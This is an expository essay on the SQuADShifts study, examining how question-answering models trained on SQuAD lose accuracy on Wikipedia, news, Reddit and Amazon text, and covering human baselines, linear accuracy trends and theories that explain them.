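For exact match on NYT, $R^2$ is only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for F1. By a rough calculation, XLNet alone accounts for most of the scatter around the exact-match trend line. Without it, the exact-match scores would probably follow a trend about as closely as the F1 scores do.

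The MARS models deviate for a different reason. The leaderboard includes several versions of MARS, and the single model from September scores 0.3 F1 higher on SQuAD than the one from June. But it scores lower on all the new test sets, by more than a point on New-Wiki, 1.8 on NYT, 2.7 on Reddit and 3.4 on Amazon, where it drops 27 places. This is what adaptive overfitting would look like in one model, though an unlucky training run could have the same effect, and the testbed as a whole shows no such pattern.

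UnsupervisedQA V1, at the bottom of the range, falls only from 54.7 on SQuAD to 49.8 on Reddit. A line with the published slope of 1.19 through the average scores, 84.7 on SQuAD and 70.7 on Reddit, would put its Reddit score at about 35. The discrepancy remains on the probit scale, where the model loses 0.12 and BERT-Large loses 0.57.

Miller and colleagues list the model without a reference, but its name suggests that its developers trained it without SQuAD's labeled questions. If so, it could not have adapted to SQuAD in particular, and its score would plausibly depend less on the source of the text. RQA+IDR, also listed without a reference, does unusually well too. It scores 71.4 on SQuAD and 59.5 on Amazon, while a model called OTF spelling scores 72.0 and 47.0.

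One apparent exception, "InfoWord BERT baseline (large)", is probably a clerical error that paired one model's SQuAD scores with another model's scores on the new test sets. It is listed with a SQuAD score of 91.3 and a drop of only 0.7 points on NYT. But its F1 scores on all four new sets are identical to those of BERT-Large, which has 92.7 on SQuAD, and its SQuAD scores are identical to those of a third submission, "Original BERT Large Cased".

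### What the fitted lines leave open

Even when $R^2$ is high, SQuAD scores may not show which of two closely matched models will do better on a new test set. $R^2$ measures the scatter around the line relative to the whole spread of scores, so even sizeable deviations look small when scores range as widely as they do on Amazon, from 45.0 to 87.2. With an $R^2$ of 0.89, models still typically fall about 3 F1 points from the line, which is more than the gap between many neighbors on the leaderboard.

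SQuAD scores separate good models from poor ones on every test set, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two good models. The aviqa-v2 and Conductor-net ensembles both score 85.5 on SQuAD, but on Amazon aviqa-v2 scores 70.3 and Conductor-net 62.3. Among the stronger models, EL-BERT is 0.2 points ahead of BERT+Sparse-Transformer on SQuAD and 2.8 points behind it on Amazon.

The number of models also overstates the independent evidence. The testbed contains five versions of MARS, many variants of BiDAF and BERT, and some near-duplicates. For example, "InfoWord (base)" and "InfoWord-Base" have the same F1 on all five test sets, to within rounding.

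The comparison is observational, since nobody raised one model's SQuAD score while holding everything else fixed. The models with the highest scores are also newer, and most were pre-trained on far more text. Either difference could help on Reddit and Amazon for reasons that have little to do with the SQuAD score. There are signs of this among old and new models with similar SQuAD scores. BERT-COMPOUND-DSS scores 88.0 on SQuAD and loses 13.8 points on Amazon, while two versions of Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, an older design, score 88.1 and lose more than 18.

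Comparing a model with its own ensemble is closer to an experiment than comparing different models. An ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained copies of a model, which raises the score without new data or a new design. The published results include 16 models that their developers submitted both singly and as an ensemble. On average the ensemble scores 2.2 points higher on SQuAD and 2.9 points higher on Amazon, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the slope of the line. The relationship therefore isn't just a difference between generations of models. It doesn't hold for every pair, though, since Conductor-net's ensemble gains 3.6 points on SQuAD and only 2.4 on Amazon.

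The lines also describe only the kind of model tested. Nearly all of these models learned question answering from the same SQuAD training set, so the lines can't show what would happen with other training data. Not every change of data produces a line, as Miller and colleagues found with the tissue slides in *Accuracy on the Line*.

### Do rankings hold on other question answering benchmarks?

The models in the testbed were trained on Wikipedia and tested on other text. A developer who can collect training data for the new text would instead want to know whether the design that scored best on SQuAD will also score best after retraining. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, using 20 modeling approaches (each an architecture together with a training procedure) and 32 benchmarks. They trained each approach from scratch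 on each benchmark's training data, or fine-tuned it if it was pre-trained, and measured exact match on that benchmark's own test questions.

They then compared the rankings. Their main measure is Kendall's $\tau$, which takes every pair of approaches and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

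Identical rankings give a $\tau$ of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Liu and colleagues take 0.8 as a rough threshold for high agreement. With 20 approaches there are 190 pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.8 means that 90 percent of them are in the same order in both rankings.

SQuAD ranks the approaches in much the same order as most other human-written benchmarks. Its $\tau$ is 0.87 with NewsQA, whose question writers saw only summaries of the articles. It is 0.84 with NaturalQuestions, 0.92 with HotpotQA and 0.77 with DROP, which focuses on numerical reasoning. The lowest $\tau$ between any two of the six human-written benchmarks compared is 0.69, for NaturalQuestions and DROP. Cutting SQuAD's training set from 88,000 to 20,000 questions changes the ranking little, with a $\tau$ of 0.94 between the two.

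Part of this agreement is easy to achieve because the pre-trained approaches score far higher than the others. On SQuAD's development set, the weakest of the ten pre-trained approaches scores 81.5 exact match, while the best of the ten others scores 73.0. Of the 190 possible pairs, 100 contain one approach from each group. A benchmark that ranked all the pre-trained approaches first but ordered each group at random would have an expected $\tau$ of about 0.53. The observed values are well above that, and Liu and colleagues report high agreement within each group too, so the finding holds, but the gap between the groups makes the agreement look stronger than it is.

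Their artificial benchmarks don't always rank models as SQuAD does. In one, the passage is 150 random words and the question is a scrambled copy of the words around a hidden answer. This benchmark reproduces SQuAD's ranking of the older approaches, which suggests that much of their progress came from better fuzzy matching of words, but it doesn't reproduce the ranking of the pre-trained ones. When the team replaced the random words with real Wikipedia passages but kept the scrambled questions, $\tau$ for the pre-trained approaches was −0.19.

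On CNN, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about news, two versions of the DocumentReader approach scored unexpectedly low. Liu and colleagues suspect that parts of its preprocessing suit only SQuAD. The most likely explanation for XLNet's poor results on the New York Times is similar.

The two studies are consistent. Designs that do better on SQuAD usually do better on other benchmarks after retraining, and models trained on SQuAD mostly keep their order on other data without retraining. But all the models can score much lower on new data even if their ranking stays the same. Liu and colleagues' results can't show how much of the loss on Reddit or Amazon data retraining would recover, because their scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Their rankings also depend somewhat on tuning. They ran each approach with its SQuAD settings and five random alternatives, so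 an approach that needs careful tuning for a particular benchmark may look worse there than it is.

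## Human readers on the same questions

If models scored low on the Reddit and Amazon questions because the questions were badly written or had wrong reference answers, human readers would score low too. Three of the researchers checked this by answering a sample of the questions. They scored almost as well on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews as on new Wikipedia articles, while BERT-Large scored about ten points lower.

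### The trial

Miller and colleagues had answers from crowdworkers but doubted that these made a good human baseline. The workers didn't know how much detail a typical SQuAD answer includes, and they got no feedback on their answers. So the graduate students and postdocs on the team answered questions themselves, using the same procedure and screens as the workers. Each first answered 500 practice questions from SQuAD's training set and compared the results with the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each new test set and about 1,000 from SQuAD's development set, because SQuAD's own test set is secret.

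The table gives each reader's F1 with its 95 percent interval, and the best score by a model trained only on SQuAD. The model score in the first row comes from the hidden test set.

| Test set | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 94.9 (93.8–96.0) | 94.9 (93.8–96.0) | 95.6 (94.5–96.6) | 95.1 | 95.1 (XLNet) |
| New-Wiki | 92.5 (91.1–93.8) | 92.4 (91.0–93.8) | 92.3 (90.8–93.8) | 92.4 | 92.3 (XLNet) |
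| NYT | 95.0 (93.9–96.1) | 96.3 (95.4–97.1) | 93.7 (92.4–95.0) | 95.0 | 92.9 (XLNet-123++) |
| Reddit | 92.4 (91.1–93.7) | 92.6 (91.3–93.9) | 91.7 (90.2–93.2) | 92.2 | 85.4 (SpanBERT) |
| Amazon | 92.6 (91.3–93.9) | 92.4 (91.1–93.7) | 91.2 (89.6–92.8) | 92.1 | 87.2 (XLNet-123++) |

The best models match human readers on Wikipedia text, but the readers lead by 2.1 points on NYT, 6.8 on Reddit and 4.9 on Amazon. The best model on Reddit is SpanBERT, a variant of BERT. The best on Amazon is XLNet-123++, which had the advantage of extra training on SQuAD's development set. If that model is excluded, the best Amazon score is XLNet-123's 85.7, and the readers' lead grows to 6.4 points.

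The exact match scores on New-Wiki support the earlier conclusion that noisy answers caused much of the loss there. The readers' average falls from 89.4 to 83.7 and XLNet's score falls from 89.9 to 84.2, so both lose 5.7 points. Both also lose 2.7 points of F1.

The readers score about as well on New-Wiki as expected of a model with their SQuAD score, but much better than expected on Amazon. Extending the Amazon trend from BERT-Large on the probit scale gives a predicted Amazon score of about 86 for a model with the readers' SQuAD score of 95.1. The readers score 92.1, so their effective robustness is more than 6 points.

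### Why SQuAD's original human score is lower

Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a human F1 of 86.8 and an exact match score of 77.0 on the SQuAD 1.0 test set, and 90.5 and 80.3 on the development set. The leaderboard lists human scores of 91.2 and 82.3 for version 1.1. All of these scores are well below what the three researchers achieved.

The human scores come from the crowdworkers' answers. For each question, the SQuAD team treated the second answer as the human prediction and scored it against the others. This is stricter than the scoring for models, because a model's answer can match any of the references, including the second.

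If the second worker marks "monsoon trough" and the two others mark "movement of the monsoon trough", the second worker's answer gets an F1 of 66.7 against theirs. A model that gives the same answer as the second worker gets 100, because that worker's answer is now one of the references. The three researchers' answers were collected in addition to the workers' answers, so they could be scored the way a model's are.

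The workers were also untrained and in a hurry, with a recommended 24 seconds per question. Someone who understands a passage can still mark two words more than the other workers did, and without feedback will keep doing so. The researchers could correct such habits during their 500 practice questions. They averaged 4.6 F1 points above the workers' 90.5 on the development set, but the published scores aren't enough to separate the effect of practice from that of the fairer comparison.

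Later datasets measured human accuracy differently. The SQuAD 2.0 paper, *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), notes that scoring a single person on version 1.1 probably underestimated human accuracy. For SQuAD 2.0, the team collected an average of 4.8 answers per question, recommended spending one minute on each question, and took the majority answer as the human prediction. *FQuAD* (2020), a French dataset modeled on SQuAD, uses each of a question's three answers in turn as the prediction and averages the results. This makes the score depend less on one worker, but each human answer is still compared with one fewer reference than a model's answer would be.

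The method of measurement can affect human scores as much as the choice of text does. *NewsQA* (2016) measured human F1 on SQuAD with its own method and got 80.7, almost ten points below the 90.5 the SQuAD team reported. Yet people often quote such scores as if they were facts about human ability. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), for example, gives human performance as "known to be" 82.304 exact match and 91.221 F1, without saying how it was measured.

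### Could the new questions simply be worse?

Some loss is unavoidable on any test set because some questions are ambiguous and some reference answers are wrong. The lowest loss any reader could achieve is called the Bayes error. If it were much higher on Amazon reviews than on Wikipedia, all models would score lower on Amazon, however good they were.

Nobody can measure the Bayes error directly, but the human scores put a ceiling on it. Write $B$ for the Bayes error and $H$ for the readers' loss, 100 minus their F1. The best possible reader does at least as well as these three, so $B \le H$ on every test set, and

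$$B_{\text{Amazon}} - B_{\text{SQuAD}} \;\le\; H_{\text{Amazon}} - 0 \;=\; 7.9$$

If noise lowers a model's score no more than it lowers the best possible reader's, worse questions can explain at most 7.9 of the 17.4 points that models lose on average, and at most 7.9 of the 11.9 that BERT-Large loses. Even that limit is too high, because it assumes that SQuAD has no noise. Miller and colleagues also conclude, without this calculation, that a change in the Bayes error can't be the whole cause of the drop.

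New-Wiki is a more precise baseline than SQuAD because using it removes most of any noise that the new collection process may have added. The table shows how much each score changes from New-Wiki to the other sets.

| | NYT | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers | +2.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| XLNet-123 | +0.6 | −7.3 | −6.5 |
| SpanBERT | +0.1 | −6.9 | −7.5 |
| BERT-Large | −0.2 | −9.6 | −10.0 |
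| AllenNLP BiDAF | −2.7 | −16.9 | −20.3 |

The readers score 2.9 points lower on Reddit and 3.0 points lower on Amazon than on SQuAD, but nearly all of that drop already appears on new Wikipedia articles. The human differences have a margin of error of one or two points, depending on whether the three readers answered the same questions. A drop as large as BERT-Large's would be far outside that margin.

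The readers do better on the newspaper articles than on New-Wiki, which may mean that the NYT questions are easier or their reference answers cleaner. Strong models should then have gained as well, but their scores hardly change. BERT-Large and XLNet-123 score two or three points lower than expected from the human scores, so news may be slightly difficult for them. This estimate is rough because the readers' scores vary most on this set, from 93.7 to 96.3.

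This reasoning assumes that human scores fall when questions get worse or harder, and some evidence supports this. For a second version of *FQuAD*, the team told its workers to write more difficult questions. Human exact match was 78.4 on the old test questions and 74.1 on the new ones.

Manual inspection also gives no sign that the Amazon questions are unusually bad. Miller and colleagues checked 1,839 of them, concentrating on those where the workers had disagreed. They threw out 46 questions and removed faulty answers from 282 others. In a check of similar size on New-Wiki, they threw out 85 and removed answers from 444. Cleaning raised the models' New-Wiki scores but lowered their Amazon scores by an average of 0.09 F1. In their random samples, they judged two Amazon questions and three Reddit questions ambiguous, fewer than on New-Wiki.

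So the Reddit and Amazon questions are about as answerable for people as the Wikipedia ones, but they could still be harder for a model. The readers had presumably seen many product reviews and online arguments before the trial, and they knew how everyday products are used, so this text was hardly out-of-distribution for them. The models had learned question answering from Wikipedia paragraphs alone. The trial shows that people can find the answers, but not that someone with only a SQuAD model's experience could.

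### What F1 does to a human score

On New-Wiki, the human readers missed an exact match on about 16 of every hundred questions but lost only 7.6 F1 points. Those answers got about half credit on average, so many of them must have overlapped with a reference answer. An F1 of 92 therefore doesn't mean that the readers misunderstood 8 percent of the text.

Rajpurkar and colleagues broke down the crowdworkers' F1 on the development set by type of answer. It was 95.4 for people's names and 93.9 for dates, but 84.5 for clauses and 82.4 for verb phrases. The most likely reason is that two people can reasonably disagree about where a clause begins and ends, whereas the boundaries of a name are obvious.

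Models have an advantage in matching the workers' answers, because they learn where workers usually start and end an answer from nearly 88,000 training questions, while the readers had practiced on 500. The readers' lead in understanding on Reddit and Amazon is therefore probably larger than the F1 scores suggest. On New-Wiki, where XLNet and the readers have similar F1 scores, the readers may still understand the passages better. F1 can't show whether they do, because a model could make up for some misreadings by better predicting how much of a sentence the workers would highlight.

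### Human baselines and "superhuman" models

Claims that models outperform people usually rest on weaker human baselines than this one. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, against a human baseline of 89.8. The report added that these scores were averages, so models had not necessarily surpassed people on every task.

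The human scores used in such comparisons are often unreliable. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines how SuperGLUE and SQuAD measured them. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a small part of the test set, while models answered all of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0 comes from 100 questions, about 3 percent of the test set, so its 95 percent interval is roughly ±6 points. The best of the five leading models scored 92.4, well within that interval. Pay also varied widely, from \$3.60 an hour on one task to \$23.75 on others, and Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores.

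The researchers object, as the SQuAD 2.0 team did, that the human baseline for SQuAD 1.1 is probably too low because it scores one arbitrary worker against the others. They report that the best model beats this baseline by 8.3 points of exact match, which puts the model's score at about 90.6. In their own trial, trained readers reached 89.4 on the development set, only about one point lower, which suggests that most of the model's lead comes from the low baseline.

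Tedeschi and colleagues ran no large human trial. They conclude that there is no real evidence for superhuman language understanding, but also that nobody can claim the opposite without human tests under proper conditions. They recommend training and motivating the people who take the test, describing who they are, and publishing their individual answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has similar requirements. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

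By these standards, the SQuADShifts trial is strong on training and on reporting each reader's score, but weak on who took part. The three readers designed the study, knew its purpose, and could see from each passage which test set it came from. They may well have tried harder than ordinary readers would. The choice of readers matters little for the argument about noise, which depends only on somebody being able to answer the questions, but it matters more for the broader claim that people are robust to a change of text, because three academics can't represent readers in general.

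The comparison with SQuAD itself has another weakness, because the readers answered development questions while the models' scores come from the test set. Models score about the same on both, but in version 1.0 the crowdworkers' F1 was 3.7 points higher on the development set. The leaderboard lists a human F1 of 91.2 for version 1.1, which suggests that most of this gap was specific to the early data. Comparisons among the four new sets avoid the problem because people and models answered questions from the same sets.

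There appears to be no later human trial on these four sets. Repeating this one with outside readers who had practiced on SQuAD but had no stake in the result would take fairly little work. At the SQuAD 2.0 team's pace of one minute per question, one person could answer 1,000 questions from each of the four sets in about 67 hours.

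## What explains the losses and the shared trend

People answer the Reddit and Amazon questions about as well as the new Wikipedia ones, but the new sets could contain more of the kinds of question that are hard for models. Miller and colleagues compared the sets by type of answer, sentence structure, type of reasoning and passage length, and each of these explains at most a small part of the losses. Models mostly do worse even on questions of the same kind. Two theories address the separate question of why different models lose so predictably, but both concern tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, so they apply only partly to F1.

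### Reweighting by kind of question

The test starts by sorting the questions in SQuAD's development set into categories and computing a model's F1 in each. It then averages these scores, giving each category the weight it has in the new set:

$$\text{predicted F1} = \sum_c w'_c\, s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the model's SQuAD score on category $c$, and $w'_c$ is that category's share of the new set. In the paper's example, half of SQuAD's answers are noun phrases and half are places. A model that scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places scores 87.5 overall. If the new set has 30 percent noun phrases and 70 percent places, the predicted score is 82.5. If the model actually scores 70 on the new set, the change in the mix explains 5 of the 17.5 points it lost.

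The team used software to sort the answers into numbers, named entities such as people and places, and grammatical types of phrase. The NYT set has more answers naming people, and the Amazon set has more adjective phrases. On Reddit, the change in the mix of answer types predicts an average loss of 2 to 3 points, but the observed loss was 14.0.

Syntactic divergence measures how much the grammatical structure of a question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. Reweighting by this measure predicts a loss of 1.9 points on Reddit. This is a little surprising, because Reddit has slightly more questions with low divergence, which should be easier. The small differences in the number of words or sentences per passage don't explain the losses either.

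The team labeled the type of reasoning by hand for 192 questions from each set. The table shows the percentage of questions with each feature, and a question can have several.

| What the reader must handle | SQuAD | New-Wiki | NYT | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 39.1 | 39.1 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Different wording that takes world knowledge | 8.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
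| Different sentence structure | 62.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Information from several sentences | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 16.7 |

Questions that need world knowledge, meaning something the passage doesn't state (for example, that a Keurig is a coffee maker), are more than twice as common on Reddit and Amazon as on SQuAD. This difference doesn't seem to explain much of the losses, because reweighting by type of reasoning predicts almost no loss.

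That prediction is rough, since 8.3 percent of 192 is only 16 questions, but a larger sample couldn't make the explanation work. The share of world-knowledge questions rises by 12 percentage points from SQuAD to Reddit. For this rise to lower F1 by 14 points, models would have to score 117 points lower on these questions than on the rest, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Even a 30-point gap would lower F1 by only 3.6 points.

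### Lower scores within each category

Reweighting assumes that a model scores the same on a given category in both sets. Write $w_c$ for the category's share of SQuAD and $s'_c$ for the model's score on it in the new set. The full loss is then

$$\sum_c w_c s_c - \sum_c w'_c s'_c = \underbrace{\sum_c (w_c - w'_c)\,s_c}_{\text{changed mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_c w'_c\,(s_c - s'_c)}_{\text{lower scores within categories}}$$

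The test measures only the loss from the changed mix of answer types. On Reddit, that accounts for 2 to 3 of the 14.0 points lost, so the other 11 or 12 must come from lower scores within answer types. For example, a model that finds a date in an encyclopedia article may miss one in a rambling Reddit post, though both answers fall in the same category.

The second sum could still miss a change in the mix of answers within a category. Noun phrases, for instance, range from technical terms to vague descriptions, and Reddit may have more of the hard ones. The team also tested one feature at a time, so features could matter more in combination than separately. Adding the losses predicted from answer type and syntactic divergence gives less than 5 points, about a third of the actual loss on Reddit.

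Newer statistical methods have the same difficulty with text. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a framework that tests separately for a changed mix of inputs and for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. When it was applied to a toxic-comment classifier's accuracy on online comments that mention women, there was evidence that a changed mix had lowered accuracy for some subgroup of the comments, but no evidence for a changed relation. To learn which features are responsible, however, the user has to name interpretable features in advance, and nobody yet knows which ones to name for SQuADShifts.

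### Worker agreement and manual cleaning

Unclear questions could also lower scores within every category. Miller and colleagues grouped the questions by how many workers gave the same answer, and found proportionally smaller losses where more workers agreed. This fits the idea that ambiguity causes some of the loss. But workers agree most readily on short answers with clear boundaries, such as names, which are probably easier to find in any text.

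Ambiguity probably doesn't explain why models do so much worse on Amazon than on New-Wiki, because the workers seem to have disagreed about equally often on both. The team accepted every question on which all three workers agreed and inspected some of the others. The resulting manually cleaned sets have 5,574 questions for New-Wiki and 6,471 for Amazon. Without the inspected questions that survived, 3,765 unanimous questions remain for New-Wiki and 4,678 for Amazon, which is 47 percent of the full set in both cases.

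Cleaning changed the models' average score by less than a point on either set. The average fell slightly on Amazon, which can happen because discarding a faulty reference answer leaves a model with fewer answers to match. The ranking of the models and the linear trend both remained after cleaning.

### A Gaussian model of the trend

A model's SQuAD score largely predicts its score on each new set, although the losses could have varied widely between models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which this kind of trend must appear.

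Each example belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, and consists of $d$ numbers, collected in a vector $x$. These vectors scatter around the point $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum $\theta \cdot x$ and guesses the class from its sign. Only the direction of $\theta$ matters, so its length can be 1. For an example of class $+1$, the sum follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, which happens with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, and the other class gives the same result by symmetry. On the probit scale, therefore,

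$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}$$

Now let the data change. The center moves to $\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes $\sigma' = \gamma\sigma$. The same calculation gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

The slope $\alpha/\gamma$ depends only on how the data changed, so every classifier shares it. The last term depends on the classifier, but it is usually small because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions, so all classifiers lie very close to one line. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 95 percent accuracy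 should fall to 87.5 percent, and one with 80 percent to 72.2. Some nonlinear classifiers followed the same line, although the proof doesn't cover them.

The linear trend fails if someone chooses $\Delta$ with knowledge of the classifiers, if a classifier has already learned about $\Delta$ from other data, or if the spread changes differently in different directions. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10 photographs. The trend had an $R^2$ of only 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in every direction, and 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

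The model fits the SQuAD results less well. With the last term near zero, its line has to pass through 50 percent on both axes, because a classifier that guesses at random between two classes gets 50 percent on any data. On the probit plot for Amazon, a line from the origin through BERT-Large's point would put the AllenNLP version of BiDAF at about 67 F1, but it scores 56.2. The observed line is lower for weak models, which isn't surprising because a randomly chosen span of text earns close to 0 F1.

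A lower line fits the equation if $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is about the same negative number for every model. The shift would then affect something the models have in common, rather than being random with respect to them. The obvious candidate is the set of SQuAD questions from which nearly all of them learned the task.

An experiment with images partly supports this. Classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 without any training on it lie closer to the diagonal than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. They still lie below it, so training on the original data seems to cause only part of the drop, and the new photographs are also somewhat harder for current methods.

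### An argument from similar models

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives a different explanation that needs no assumptions about the shape of the data. It starts from the observation that models tend to succeed on the same examples.

Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 percent, and each correctly answers every question that a weaker one does. All three then answer the same 60 percent correctly. The two better models both answer another 10 percent, only the best answers a further 10 percent, and none answers the remaining 20 percent. Let $p_2$ be the fraction of questions that the middle model answers correctly but the weakest does not, and let $p_3$ be the fraction that the best model answers correctly but the middle one does not.

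On a new test set, these shares become $q_2$ and $q_3$. If the ordering of the models still holds, the line from the weakest model to the middle one has slope $q_2/p_2$, and the line from there to the best one has slope $q_3/p_3$. The three points lie on a single line if the two slopes are equal, meaning both shares have grown or shrunk by the same factor.

Examples that all three models get right, or all three get wrong, don't affect the differences between the models' scores. If many examples move from the first group to the second, every model loses the same number of points and the line shifts down, so the models can all lose many points and still follow a clear trend.

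Suppose the two factors differ, but both lie between $1-\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$. A little algebra shows that the middle model's vertical distance from the line through the other two is at most

$$(\delta_1+\delta_2)\,\frac{p_2\,p_3}{p_2+p_3}$$

If both shares are 10 percent and both $\delta$s are 0.2, this comes to 2 percentage points. Mania and Sra's full result adds small terms for exceptions to the ordering on the new data.

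Similar models alone aren't enough to produce a linear trend. Mania and Sra construct a case where the accuracies of three perfectly ordered models go from 60, 70 and 80 percent to 50, 90 and 90, because one group of examples becomes four times as common and another disappears. The middle model ends up 20 points above the line through the other two. A moderate shift alone isn't enough either. If the three models made independent errors, a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to its rebuilt test set could change their accuracies to 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6 percent, making the middle model the worst.

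Real image classifiers come close to being ordered, meaning that a stronger model rarely gets an example wrong that a weaker one gets right. Mania and Sra checked every pair among 66 ImageNet models and found that such examples made up less than 9 percent of the data for every pair, and less than 5 percent for 76 percent of the pairs. It is not known whether the models are so similar because of their shared training data, their designs, or something else.

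Their analysis also suggests caution in interpreting the good fit on the probit scale. For the ImageNet models, a straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.988 on the ordinary percentage scale and 0.998 on the probit scale, but two joined line segments reach 0.997 on the percentage scale. The Amazon scores, which rise more steeply among the better models, may likewise fit the probit scale well simply because it bends in roughly the right place.

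### From right or wrong to partial credit

Mania and Sra's argument also applies to F1 if one measures a better model's gain by adding up its increases in F1 on each question, rather than by counting the additional questions it answers correctly. The same inequality holds if the better model never scores lower on any question and the average gains from one model to the next change by similar factors between test sets.

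The first condition is harder to meet with partial credit. Two models may find the same phrase but only one may include "movement of the", and the weaker model can easily score higher on that question by luck. Exact match has no partial credit, so the original argument applies to it directly. Yet the exact-match scores follow their lines less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 on Reddit and 0.85 on Amazon, compared with about 0.9 for F1 on both. Perhaps this is because one extra word reduces a full exact-match score to zero but lowers F1 only partly.

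The factors also differ on Amazon, where the slope between BiDAF and BERT-Large is about twice the slope between the weak UQA model and BiDAF. BiDAF therefore lies 5.8 points below the line through the other two models, a large deviation from a linear trend. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a close fit only when the shift is moderate.

Research on predicting scores without reference answers gives direct evidence of how similar question answering models are to one another. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures the agreement between two models by scoring each one's answers as if the other's were the references. Agreement on SQuAD linearly predicts agreement on the Amazon set, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. For many shifts in image data, the agreement line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line, so one can estimate accuracy on new data without labels.

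*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to pre-trained language models fine-tuned on SQuAD. The method works best when each copy of a model starts fine-tuning with a different random final layer. Its estimates are then off by an average of 3.5 percent on Reddit and 6.3 percent on Amazon. If the copies differ only in the order of their training questions, the errors grow to 9.6 and 10.3 percent, because the copies agree too much on the new text.

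For the two lines to match, models must agree much less on the new text than on SQuAD, and they can't all fail by picking the same wrong span. This is consistent with Mania and Sra's argument, which requires models to fail on the same questions but doesn't require them to give the same wrong answers.

Similar lines appear in measures other than test scores. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models on examples of bad behavior in one field, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often it appeared in others. On the probit scale, the rates in two fields followed a shared line with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for nearly every pair they tried. But the slope depended on which layers they trained. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they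 trained only the last three. In the Gaussian model, the slope depends only on the data, so that model can't fully explain the lines seen in language models.

### Do the losses reveal shortcuts?

SQuAD models might share a reliance on shortcuts, which are rules that work for many training questions without any real understanding. For example, a model could pick the plausible answer nearest to words from the question. Researchers often take a low out-of-distribution score as a sign that a model relies on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption.

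They took ten models trained on SQuAD, half of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and looked for five shortcuts that earlier research had described:

- choosing an answer close to words from the question
- choosing an answer that shares words with the question
- matching rare words between question and answer
- expecting an answer of a certain length
- choosing the first entity of the right type, such as the first person named when the question begins with "who"

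For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those it solves and those it doesn't, and measured how much lower a model's exact match score was on the second group. For the shortcut based on closeness to the question's words, the relative drop was 11.6 percent for BERT-Base and 5.0 percent for the stronger ELECTRA-Large. The drop was largest for answer length in every model, between 10 and 17 percent.

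They then ranked the models by these drops and by their scores on five other question answering datasets, and used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the rankings. A high value means that models with better scores rely less on shortcuts. Finally, they trained one model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn and measured its average drop. The paper gives two slightly different correlations for the first two datasets.

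| Dataset | $\tau$ between score and low reliance on shortcuts | Average drop after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD validation | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Scores on two of the five out-of-distribution tests, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, barely predict how much a model relies on these shortcuts, and the other three predict it little better than SQuAD does. T5-Large, for instance, ranks first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop is 4.7 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for ELECTRA-Large. Ten models form only 45 pairs, so one pair changing order moves $\tau$ by 0.04. NewsQA's advantage over SQuAD is only about one pair, but the low values for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are much more reliable.

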